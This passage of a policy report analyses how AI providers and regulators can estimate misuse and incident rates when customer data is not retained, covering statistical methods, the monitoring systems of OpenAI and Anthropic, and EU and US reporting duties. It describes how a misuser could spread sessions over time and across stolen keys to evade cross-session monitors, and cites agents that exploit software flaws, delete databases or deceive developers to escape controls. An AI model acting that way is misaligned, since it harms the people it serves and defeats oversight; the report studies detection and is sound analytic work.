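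Knowing why records are missing can narrow the range further. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which estimated HIV prevalence in Malawi, separated people who gave no result for reasons connected with HIV from those who gave none for unrelated reasons. Suppose 150,000 of the hidden accounts are hidden by an employer's contract and 50,000 by the user's own choice. If the employees behave like visible users, and the people who chose to hide are at most five times as risky, the true rate is between 0.095% and 0.12%. The actual rate in the example is 0.14%, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Any assumption that narrows the range can exclude the true rate in this way. A provider that cannot tell why a particular record is missing can still set a limit on the share that is missing for reasons connected with failures. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown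 mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* develops this approach.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases to estimate how much the chance of harm rises with automation. It notes that the bounds widen as a larger share of incidents goes unreported. The paper leaves the calculation to future work, but it is easy to do with the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, in which 8% of the records about AI assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved actual harm. If half of the incidents of each type are missing, the true share with harm could be anywhere from 4% to 54% for assistants and from 27% to 77% for autonomous systems. The two ranges would not overlap if fewer than about 32% of incidents were missing. The missing share is almost certainly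 far higher, so the bounds cannot show whether harm is more common in incidents involving autonomous systems.

### Using the overlap between two sources

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents two sources both missed.

Suppose a regulator's files contain 200 AI incidents from one year and an independent database contains 150, with 30 in common. The database found 30 of the regulator's 200, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the incidents, its 150 imply a total of 1,000:

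$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{30} = 1{,}000$$

Together the sources found 320 different incidents, so about 680 are missing from both. Because only 30 incidents appear in both, chance alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 700 to 1,260.

Epidemiologists often use the method. *Hepatitis A surveillance* compared 547 cases reported by doctors in Catalonia with 216 reported by laboratories, found 105 in both lists, and estimated a total of 1,121. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, estimated that the database of spontaneous reports contained only 6.1% of cases, while a group of patients whom researchers had examined closely included 75%.

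The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one doesn't change its chance of being in the other. If the regulator's staff read the database and open files on what they find there, the overlap might be 60 instead of 30, and the estimate would fall to 500. If companies that report to the regulator try to keep incidents out of the press, the overlap might be 10, and the estimate would rise to 3,000. *Legionnaires’ disease* describes an example of the first problem in Belgium, where the microbiologists who supplied one list also had a legal duty to report cases to the other. It warns that its estimated total was probably too low, which would make official reporting look more complete than it was.

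Two sources are not enough to detect this problem. The hepatitis study reports an odds ratio of 0.99 as evidence that its sources were independent, but this appears circular, because the same ratio results from using the study's estimate of 463 unseen cases, which already assumes independence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources, but found only one French study that had used three.

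The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are poor candidates because both rely mainly on news articles, so a large overlap between them would mostly reflect their shared reliance on the press. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to add direct submissions and court rulings. Court rulings might make a more independent second source, though journalists also report on trials.

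Even independent sources give misleading totals when some incidents are much easier to find than others. The 200 and 150 incidents could have come from two very different groups:

| | Regulator | Database | In both | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at famous companies | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Incidents at obscure companies | 150 | 100 | 5 | 3,000 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 30 | 3,100 |

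The sources are independent within each group, and the formula gives the right answer for each. Applied to all the incidents at once, it gives 1,000 instead of 3,100, because incidents at famous companies make up most of the overlap. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) proves that when some cases are more likely than others to appear on both of two lists, the estimate tends to be too low. With three or more lists, it can be too low or too high. AI incidents probably differ greatly in their chances of being recorded, because databases favour dramatic events and well-known companies. *Whose Risks Count?* found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any publicly traded company in its data except Alphabet.

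Binette and Steorts also tested the method on estimates of modern slavery, where it has influenced policy. Organisations in the UK had listed 2,744 potential victims, and the government estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000 while preparing a new law in 2015. To check such estimates, Binette and Steorts used the other lists to estimate how many people were on one list, a number they already knew. On data from several countries, four versions of the method gave estimates averaging 16% to 41% too low. That is fairly encouraging, but the test included only people whom some organisation had already found.

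Some incidents have no chance of appearing in either source. If a firm with ZDR never publishes its failures and no outsider notices them, they are not among the 680 missing incidents. There could be 5,000 such failures without any change to the counts of 200, 150 and 30. The method requires every incident to have some chance of capture, and, as *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda* points out, people can refuse capture in a way that animals cannot. The estimate of 1,000 therefore covers only incidents that could have been captured, and opting out can remove an incident from that group.

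Privacy protection also makes it harder to tell whether two records describe the same incident. If analysts missed 10 of the 30 matches because one source had removed company names, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* could hardly check its matches because one of its databases was strictly anonymous. AI databases also count in different units. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a malware campaign is one record however many victims it had, while a regulator might have a file for each victim.

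### Auditing hidden accounts at random

The most reliable way to learn about hidden accounts is to examine some of them, chosen at random from users who have agreed to it or whose contracts allow it. If the true rate among hidden accounts is about 3 per 1,000, and the provider wants to be within 1 per 1,000 of it with 95% confidence, the number of accounts it needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.003 \times 0.997}{0.001^2} \approx 11{,}500$$

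An audit of that size would find about 34 cases and estimate the rate among hidden accounts at between 2 and 4 per 1,000. Including the visible accounts gives an overall rate between 0.12% and 0.16%. Examining 6% of the hidden accounts would narrow the range from 20 percentage points to 0.04.

A random sample also gives capture-recapture the independence between sources that it needs, because the auditor's choices cannot depend on what the other source has found. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, used this design to count breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had already reported 64 confirmed recurrences. A review of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients found 19 unreported ones. The sample included 188 of the 965 patients without a confirmed report,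 so the 19 scale up to about 98. Adding the 64 gives 162, with a 95% interval of 130 to 204, so the hospitals had reported about 40% of the recurrences. The random sample alone gave nearly the same total with a wider interval, 113 to 206. An AI provider could combine its customers' voluntary incident reports with an audit in the same way.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample only after voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected cannot affect who volunteers. A provider should likewise draw its sample of accounts after the month it wants to measure, because a user who knows about the audit in advance can behave well until it is over. Under ZDR, the provider would have no data to examine by then, so every customer in the scheme would have to keep its own logs for the month, knowing that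 an auditor might ask for them.

Refusals can undo much of an audit's benefit. Suppose a fifth of the hidden users would refuse an audit, and their misuse rate is 11 per 1,000, compared with 1 per 1,000 among those who would agree. The overall hidden rate is still 3 per 1,000, but the audit would find 1 per 1,000, the same as for visible accounts, and the provider would wrongly conclude that opting out made no difference. Inviting more people until 11,500 had agreed would not correct the error. With no assumption about the refusers, the range for the overall rate would run from about 0.1% to 4.1%, still much narrower than without an audit. A contract can prevent refusals by making audits compulsory for the firms that sign it, but the firms that most dislike audits may go elsewhere.

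Errors in recognising misuse matter as well, because misuse is so rare. Suppose the auditor uses a classifier that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000. It would flag about 39 of the 11,500 accounts, of which 28 would be real cases and 11 false alarms. The apparent rate is 3.4 per 1,000. If the auditor knows both error rates, a simple correction recovers the true one:

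$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.0034 - 0.001}{0.8 - 0.001} \approx 0.003$$

But if the classifier actually flags two innocent accounts in 1,000 and the auditor still assumes one, the corrected estimate is 4.2 per 1,000. To measure a false alarm rate of 1 per 1,000 to within 0.5 per 1,000, the auditor would have to check about 15,000 innocent accounts, which is more accounts than the audit itself covers.

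It is much easier for people to read the 39 flagged accounts and discard the false alarms, but this leaves out the cases the classifier missed. A second, independent reviewer could help estimate those. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses a similar method, in which a factory uses two inspectors to estimate how many defects both have overlooked. If one reviewer finds 24 cases in the sample, the other finds 20, and they agree on 16, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 30 cases in total. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers miss the same well-disguised attacks, which seems likely.

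Random audits cannot measure the rarest misuse. Estimating a rate of 3 per million to within 1 per million would require auditing about 11.5 million accounts, and the provider in the example has only 200,000 hidden ones. If it audited 11,500 of them and found no attempt to build a weapon, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one hidden account in 3,800 was making such an attempt, so there could still be about 50 such accounts.

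## Monitoring use without the provider keeping the content

The monitoring systems that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 are meant to find misuse without showing a customer's text to the provider's staff, but some record still has to exist. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Whoever holds that record can later check an incident, count it or choose not to disclose it.

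### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In the simplest design, the provider stores the content. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that staff sent its leaders an internal study on 29 March 2026 of how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. Ten weeks later, it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models, including for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic says its classifiers can recognise some campaigns, including state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by looking across many requests.

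By default, only software examines the stored text. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, and only under controlled conditions, for example after a classifier has flagged it. Each time, the system adds an entry to a log that reviewers cannot change or suppress. Eligible customers can also hold the encryption keys and receive records of who opened their data. The system deletes the text after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

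When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can find out what happened, and the customer knows only what Anthropic passes on. A reviewer can tell an attack from a false alarm, so Anthropic can count confirmed cases. Estimating what the classifiers missed is harder, because somebody would have to open conversations that no classifier had flagged, and the access controls exist largely to prevent that. Anthropic could instead run a better classifier over the stored text before the 30 days are up.

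The rule still applies by default, and since 9 November it has covered Claude Fable 5.2. But after many firms refused to use Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a temporary exemption, which it says lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 under ZDR for their own internal business applications. Most public chatbots, whose users nobody has vetted, presumably remain under the 30-day rule, although certain products built on Claude may offer the exemption to their own business customers. Anthropic still checks exempt traffic with real-time classifiers and can withdraw the exemption. Until a replacement is in place, exempt customers are using the models that prompted the rule with request-by-request checks, which Anthropic considered inadequate for those models.

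### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. Its software looks for patterns across related requests, which stay in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer holds. When the software finds something, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI staff cannot open the content even after an alert, except for images flagged as possible child abuse material. The customer can choose to send them text to appeal or to help an investigation.

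The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers of the system. Axios notes that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. OpenAI stores most chats on those plans anyway.

With only a category and a severity, OpenAI could publish some useful statistics, such as how many high-severity cyber signals it receives per million requests from ZDR customers. OpenAI already sorts some agent failures into standard types. Its *Retrieve a safety alert* describes notices that a customer's software can fetch, each with a time, the model's name and one of four types: a possible unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity, or "other". The retailer's deleted database would be classed as unintended destructive activity, if the software recognised it.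 Many incident reports lack standard types and model names. For ZDR requests, however, the field that explains the alert is empty.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers readers to one. The documentation also shows that the arrangements have become more complicated than the August preview suggested. OpenAI lists three:

- **ZDR with Private Safety Processing.** The customer sets up its own storage and meets further technical requirements.
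- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing.** OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. It then keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it.
- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI can withdraw ZDR where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

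Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests as well as the flagged content. If it draws that sample at random, its software could use the sample to estimate how much misuse the first checks miss. Data from Safety Retention would be much more skewed, because OpenAI would be reading the flagged messages of customers it already had reason to worry about. A misuse rate based on those customers would greatly overstate the rate among ZDR customers in general.

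### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic sends the flags directly to the customer, and Anthropic employees do not have to review anything.

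*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system whose public beta opened on 23 November. When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it from the company's cloud storage or through an API. The system also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, such as one that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. Once the text has reached the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.

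Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. How useful these reports are for incident statistics depends on what the team must include. Anthropic would learn very little from a message that the case is closed, while a standard form could record whether the misuse was real, what kind it was and whether anyone was harmed.

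On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. Anthropic may therefore learn less about these customers than about those who buy from it directly. The level of access also varies by customer, because customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. If Anthropic's reviewers confirm fewer cases, the reason could simply be that more customers have chosen automated review.

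### Clio and the analysis of groups

Another way to protect individual users is to study only groups of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic did this with its own chat app:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
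3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Software arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

The models have instructions in the first and third steps to leave out private information. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model then removes descriptions that still contain private details. The broad definition of "private" covers anything that could identify a 15-person business. Tamkin and colleagues checked the output from 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions.

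In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to do it every week.

Clio's main advantage for incident research is that analysts don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated free Claude accounts that were writing spam for search engines. Anthropic also used it to find topics where its safety classifiers flagged too much or too little. However, Clio only shows groups above a minimum size, which protects a lone patient's privacy but can also hide a lone attacker. When something looks wrong, analysts see a pattern and have to go back to the accounts involved to investigate it.

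Clio's published results left out all business customers, including those with zero data retention (ZDR). Clio has to process the text of conversations, so it can't analyze them after a provider has discarded them. A provider could in principle run a similar tool on logs in a customer's own cloud, but a description of one firm's conversations might identify the firm, which Clio's rules forbid.

### One stolen key, 40 sessions

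Suppose a payments company with ZDR accidentally publishes an API key. A thief finds it and, over 20 days, uses it in 40 sessions to plan and carry out a cyberattack on a hospital. Each session looks like routine security work, so the checks on individual requests rate every one as harmless. The thief sends the requests directly to the provider, so they never pass through the payments company's software or appear in its logs. Assume any system able to compare the sessions recognises the attack on day 21.

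| Arrangement | What the provider knows | What the payments company knows | What a regulator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR alone | Extra use from unfamiliar network addresses | A larger bill | Nothing |
| 30-day retention | The full text, once an approved reviewer opens it | Whatever the provider passes on | Only what one of them reports |
| Private Safety Processing | A category and a severity | The full alert, and the text in its storage | Only what one of them reports |
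| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Possibly only what the customer reports back | The Safety Case, and the text in its storage | Only what one of them reports |
| Clio, as published in 2024 | Nothing, because the study excluded API traffic | Nothing | Nothing |

Under 30-day retention, the provider can find the hospital's name in the text and warn the hospital. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can block the key but doesn't know whom to warn. Only the payments company can identify the hospital, and to warn it, the company would have to admit that its own stolen key was used in the attack. A security team that acts quickly and honestly would still give the warning, but a legal department might delay it for a few weeks.

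The two newer systems improve on ZDR alone. Under ZDR, the thief may be the only person with a copy of the 40 sessions. With customer-held storage, the payments company also has a copy, provided the system saves everything sent with the key.

A thief could still escape detection by spreading the 40 sessions evenly over four months, because a 30-day window would then contain only about ten of them. The thief could also use several firms' keys, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's September report did. With ten keys, each victim's storage would hold four sessions, and only software that compared different customers' records could detect the whole attack. Anthropic stresses the need to compare accounts, and OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks, but neither company says in its announcement whether its system can compare storage belonging to different customers.

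### Detection improves, disclosure becomes the problem

In the million-account example, 200,000 hidden accounts contain 600 cases of misuse that the provider cannot see. If all of these customers adopted a system like EFS and it detected 70% of the cases, it would find 420. That would be a large gain in detection, but the customers, rather than the provider, would have the information about those cases.

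Suppose 300 of them are minor and 120 are serious, and customers report half of the minor cases to the provider but only a tenth of the serious ones, because serious cases bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The provider then learns of 150 minor cases and 12 serious ones. Serious cases made up 29% of what the system detected but only 7% of what customers disclosed.

The overall rate could also become less accurate. If the provider announces that it now monitors all million accounts and adds the 162 disclosed cases to the 800 it already knew of, its published rate falls from 1 to 0.96 per 1,000, while the true rate is 1.4. The product then looks safer even though the newly monitored customers are riskier. To avoid this, the provider should count an account as covered only if it would learn about misuse there, and should publish the two groups' rates separately.

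Private Safety Processing avoids this problem because OpenAI receives a signal whether or not the customer says anything, but OpenAI can't read the text to remove false alarms. Suppose its software also catches 70% of cases and wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000. Suppose too that the hidden accounts are the safer ones from the earlier example, with 40 cases in 200,000 accounts. OpenAI would then receive about 228 signals, of which 200 would be false, and the apparent misuse rate would be nearly six times the true one.

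OpenAI could correct for false alarms only if it knew how often they occur. Measuring that rate on consumer chats might not help much, since a bank's security tests look different from a student's questions. Appeals would provide some information, but customers have a reason to contest correct flags too.

Even so, an incident that a customer has kept to itself is easier to recover than one that left no record. Customers who use EFS with their own storage already keep the logs that a random audit, or a count like those of the FDA's Sentinel system, would need. If every firm ran the same counting program on its logs, whether it answered would no longer depend on whether it had something to report. (The firms would have to agree to this, or the law would have to require it.)

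### Whether customers will investigate

According to Gogia, in CBINEWS, ZDR shifts the burden of investigating from the provider to the customer. Large firms may do this job better than the provider. A bank's security team can check whether an alarming session was an authorised test, and its staff are cleared to read confidential files that outside reviewers should not see. If someone steals the bank's key, the bank also has a strong reason to stop the attack.

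Banks were unusually well represented among the firms that helped design EFS. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial industry security group worked on the design with Anthropic for months. A software firm with 20 employees may have the same confidentiality obligations but no one assigned to open Safety Cases. If small firms leave their cases unread, confirmed misuse will appear concentrated in large ones.

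The person misusing the model may also work for the customer. If a firm's owner is using a model for fraud, sending the Safety Case to the firm warns the fraudster. Both companies vet the customers who get ZDR, which makes this less likely, and OpenAI would at least have a signal of its own and could suspend the account. A provider could also require an answer within a set time and restrict the account if none came, though a determined fraudster would send a false answer. Lying would be riskier if an auditor whom the customer had accepted in its contract randomly checked a small share of closed cases.

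### Checking the software

Privacy-minded customers worry about automated access to their data. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise to keep employees away from the data doesn't cover the company's systems. Software has to decrypt a conversation to search it, wherever the conversation is stored. The article also objects that neither company had disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit of its design.

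This description is fair, since both systems offer less privacy than running a model on private hardware. Customer-held storage also creates a privacy risk that ZDR does not, because it leaves a copy of the text that an intruder could steal or a court could demand. The article notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

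Technical controls can reduce how much a customer has to trust the provider. *Improving Safety with Privacy* (Tetali), the summary of a talk by an OpenAI engineer, proposes using confidential computing and remote attestation for safety checks. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. In remote attestation, the processor signs a fingerprint of that program. The customer compares the fingerprint with one that an auditor has approved and releases the decryption key only if they match.

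Attestation identifies the program but does not prove that it is harmless. If an approved scanner sends out whole conversations instead of categories, its fingerprint will still match. Auditors have to examine the code, and again whenever the provider updates it, which could be every week if attackers keep changing their methods. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

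Audits find mistakes in systems of this kind. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* discusses a review of Meta's Private Processing by the security firm Trail of Bits. Meta's system hid users' identities from its servers, but a malicious server could have given each user a different encryption key and then recognised users by their keys. The technical standard Meta was following already required a defence against this.

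OpenAI has since started to give outsiders more access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If their work includes Private Safety Processing, they could plant simulated attacks in test accounts and publish the share that the software caught. This would improve incident statistics more than a privacy audit alone, because readers need the detection rate to interpret a count of signals.

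The exact criteria for flags probably have to stay secret, but a provider could publish the broad categories it flags and the date of every significant change to the criteria. Without those dates, nobody outside the company could tell whether a jump in cyber signals reflected more attacks or a more sensitive classifier.

### Adding up secret counts

Some firms might share a count of their incidents if nobody could learn their individual number. A method called secure aggregation makes this possible. Suppose three firms had 4, 0 and 7 incidents. Each splits its number into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each of two servers:

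| Firm | Incidents | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 61 | −57 |
| Second | 0 | −23 | 23 |
| Third | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| Total | 11 | 50 | −39 |

The servers publish only their totals, and 50 − 39 gives the correct total, 11. Neither server can work out any firm's number unless the two share what they received. Real systems use much larger random numbers. Another technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, but it takes far more computing power, so it is more practical for adding up counts than for running a large model over every conversation.

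Secure aggregation reveals only the combined total, so firms have less reason to withhold a high count out of embarrassment. It also makes false reports harder to catch. If the firms' true counts add up to 11 and a firm with 7 enters 0 instead, the published total is 4, and nobody can trace the error to that firm. Secret counts are therefore more trustworthy when audited software produces them automatically than when managers type them in.

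### Noisy counts and rare events

An exact total can still give a firm away. If the total is 11 one month and 15 the next, and only one firm has joined in between, people may guess that the newcomer had four incidents. Differential privacy limits such guesses by adding random noise before publication. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one account's data, and any set S of possible results,

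$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P[M(D') \in S]$$

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, including one account can make any published result at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without that account. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and needs more noise.

For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one account could change the count. If each account adds at most one case, Δ is 1, and with ε = 1 the noise is within about 3 of zero 95% of the time.

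The added noise hardly matters for common problems. The 600 hidden cases might be published as 598 or 603, an error much smaller than the effects of selection. For rare events, the noise can make the count uninformative. If there were truly two attempts to build a biological weapon, the published figure would usually fall between −1 and 5. A published figure of 1 would be equally likely whether there had been two attempts or none.

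Protecting a whole firm reduces accuracy much more than protecting one account, because a firm may have hundreds of accounts. Suppose the analysts cap each firm's contribution at 50 cases. Δ is then 50, and the noise at ε = 1 usually adds or subtracts less than 150, so the published figure for 600 cases could easily be 500 or 700. The cap also biases the statistics, because a firm with 200 cases would count as having 50. The statistics would therefore understate misuse most at the firms with the most cases.

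Frequent publication makes each count noisier. If the same accounts can appear every month and the total ε for the year must stay at 1, each monthly count can use an ε of only 1/12. The noise then spans about 36 in either direction. A regulator would do better to publish common categories monthly and rare ones once a year, or only as a total over several years.

Analysts should also publish negative counts unchanged. With ε = 1 and Δ = 1, changing every negative count to zero would add an average of half a case to each empty category. A table with 1,000 empty categories would then show about 500 incidents that never happened.

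Tamkin and colleagues note that formal guarantees like this are difficult to apply to Clio because it produces written descriptions instead of numbers. Clio uses a simpler protection, which is to leave out groups below a minimum size. This always removes the smallest groups, and readers can't tell how many are missing. Noise, by contrast, raises some counts and lowers others by an amount that statisticians can calculate, so its effect largely averages out over many counts. Neither method corrects for firms that don't take part.

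The rarest and most serious incidents call for individual reports, with strict limits on who may read them, rather than a noisy count. After a confirmed attempt to build a weapon, for example, investigators need the details of that attempt, which matter far more than the total number of attempts.

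## Reporting duties and evidence from outside the provider

Under the new monitoring systems, a firm can learn about a serious attack that neither its AI provider nor any regulator knows about. A law could require someone to report it. The European Union has two such reporting duties, California has one, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. All four mainly cover incidents that a company already knows about.

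### Who must report, and when

The EU's AI Act has one duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider 15 days to tell the national authorities about a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The clock starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, "where applicable", when the deployer does. (The deployer is the organisation using the system.)

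The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), did not change that date. But it postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably doesn't apply to any system yet. Even after those dates, most systems already on the market will stay exempt unless their designs change significantly.

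The duty for general-purpose models is further along. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

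Providers can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply. The code sets four deadlines for an initial report, from two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Signatories then update the report every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

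California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers only catastrophic harm, injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

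New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The act could still face federal opposition, since *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes it as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

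| Duty | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider | Awareness by the provider or, where applicable, the deployer | 2 to 15 days | Not postponed, but the rules defining "high-risk" start in December 2027 |
| EU, most capable models | The model's provider | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days under the code | In force and enforceable |
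| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Most everyday failures fall outside all four duties. The retailer's coding agent was not a high-risk system, and deleting a customer database is not a catastrophe. The EU code covers serious harm to property, but a day of lost orders is unlikely to qualify.

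### Knowing and finding out

In the earlier example, a thief used a payments company's stolen API key to plan and carry out an attack on a hospital. Suppose the attack shut the hospital down, and the provider had stored nothing under zero data retention (ZDR).

Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, which might never happen. If police found the model's name on the thief's laptop six months later, the provider would have five days to send an initial report, because the code treats the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach. It would later have to report an analysis of the cause, including the thief's inputs and the model's outputs, but it would have neither. Signatories must provide information only "to the best of their knowledge" and record what they lack, so the provider could comply fully with a mostly blank report.

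If the EU's AI Office, which receives the reports, counted those that lacked the inputs and noted the reasons, it would have a rough measure of how often privacy arrangements prevent an investigation.

Now suppose the payments company holds the logs. It has the full text and knows about the hospital. But none of the four duties applies to it, because it is not a model developer and its software is not high-risk. Banking or cybersecurity law may require it to report the stolen key, though perhaps not the model's role. It can also volunteer the information. New York will accept reports from the public, and EU signatories commit to telling their customers about reporting channels.

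A customer using a high-risk system will have clearer obligations once the rules for those systems apply. The *Serious incident guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, says that such a customer, called a deployer, must notify the authorities itself if it cannot reach the provider.

New York's "reasonable belief" test prevents a developer from delaying its report by putting off a formal decision, but it does not help when the developer has no facts. A safety signal might provide some facts, but in the previous section's example only 28 of 228 signals were real. A one-in-eight chance is probably too low for a reasonable belief, even if the threat were serious enough for New York's law. The test also gives developers a reason to tolerate false alarms, because a developer that improved its software until most signals were real would have to report sooner.

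EU law partly requires providers to look for incidents. Providers of the most capable models must "keep track of" them, and signatories of the code must review police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. The Commission's list of further monitoring methods includes user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and "privacy-preserving logging", but these are examples for signatories to consider, so a provider could sign the code without logging any content.

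For high-risk systems, the Act requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. This provision is the most likely to reveal hidden failures, but it has been postponed to December 2027. Article 73 requires an investigation only after the provider has reported an incident. By then, a provider on ordinary API terms may have deleted the text.

The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office a stronger power: if a company built both an AI system and its underlying model, the Office can order it to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This could cover a provider's own chat app. Such an order can preserve future records but cannot recover conversations the company never stored.

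### How privacy law limits a duty to find out

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows companies to collect only the personal data they need for a given purpose and to keep it only as long as necessary. A new law could make incident detection one of those purposes, but the law would still have to be proportionate. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. Those records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. A rule that made AI providers store every conversation would be harder to defend because it would cover the content as well.

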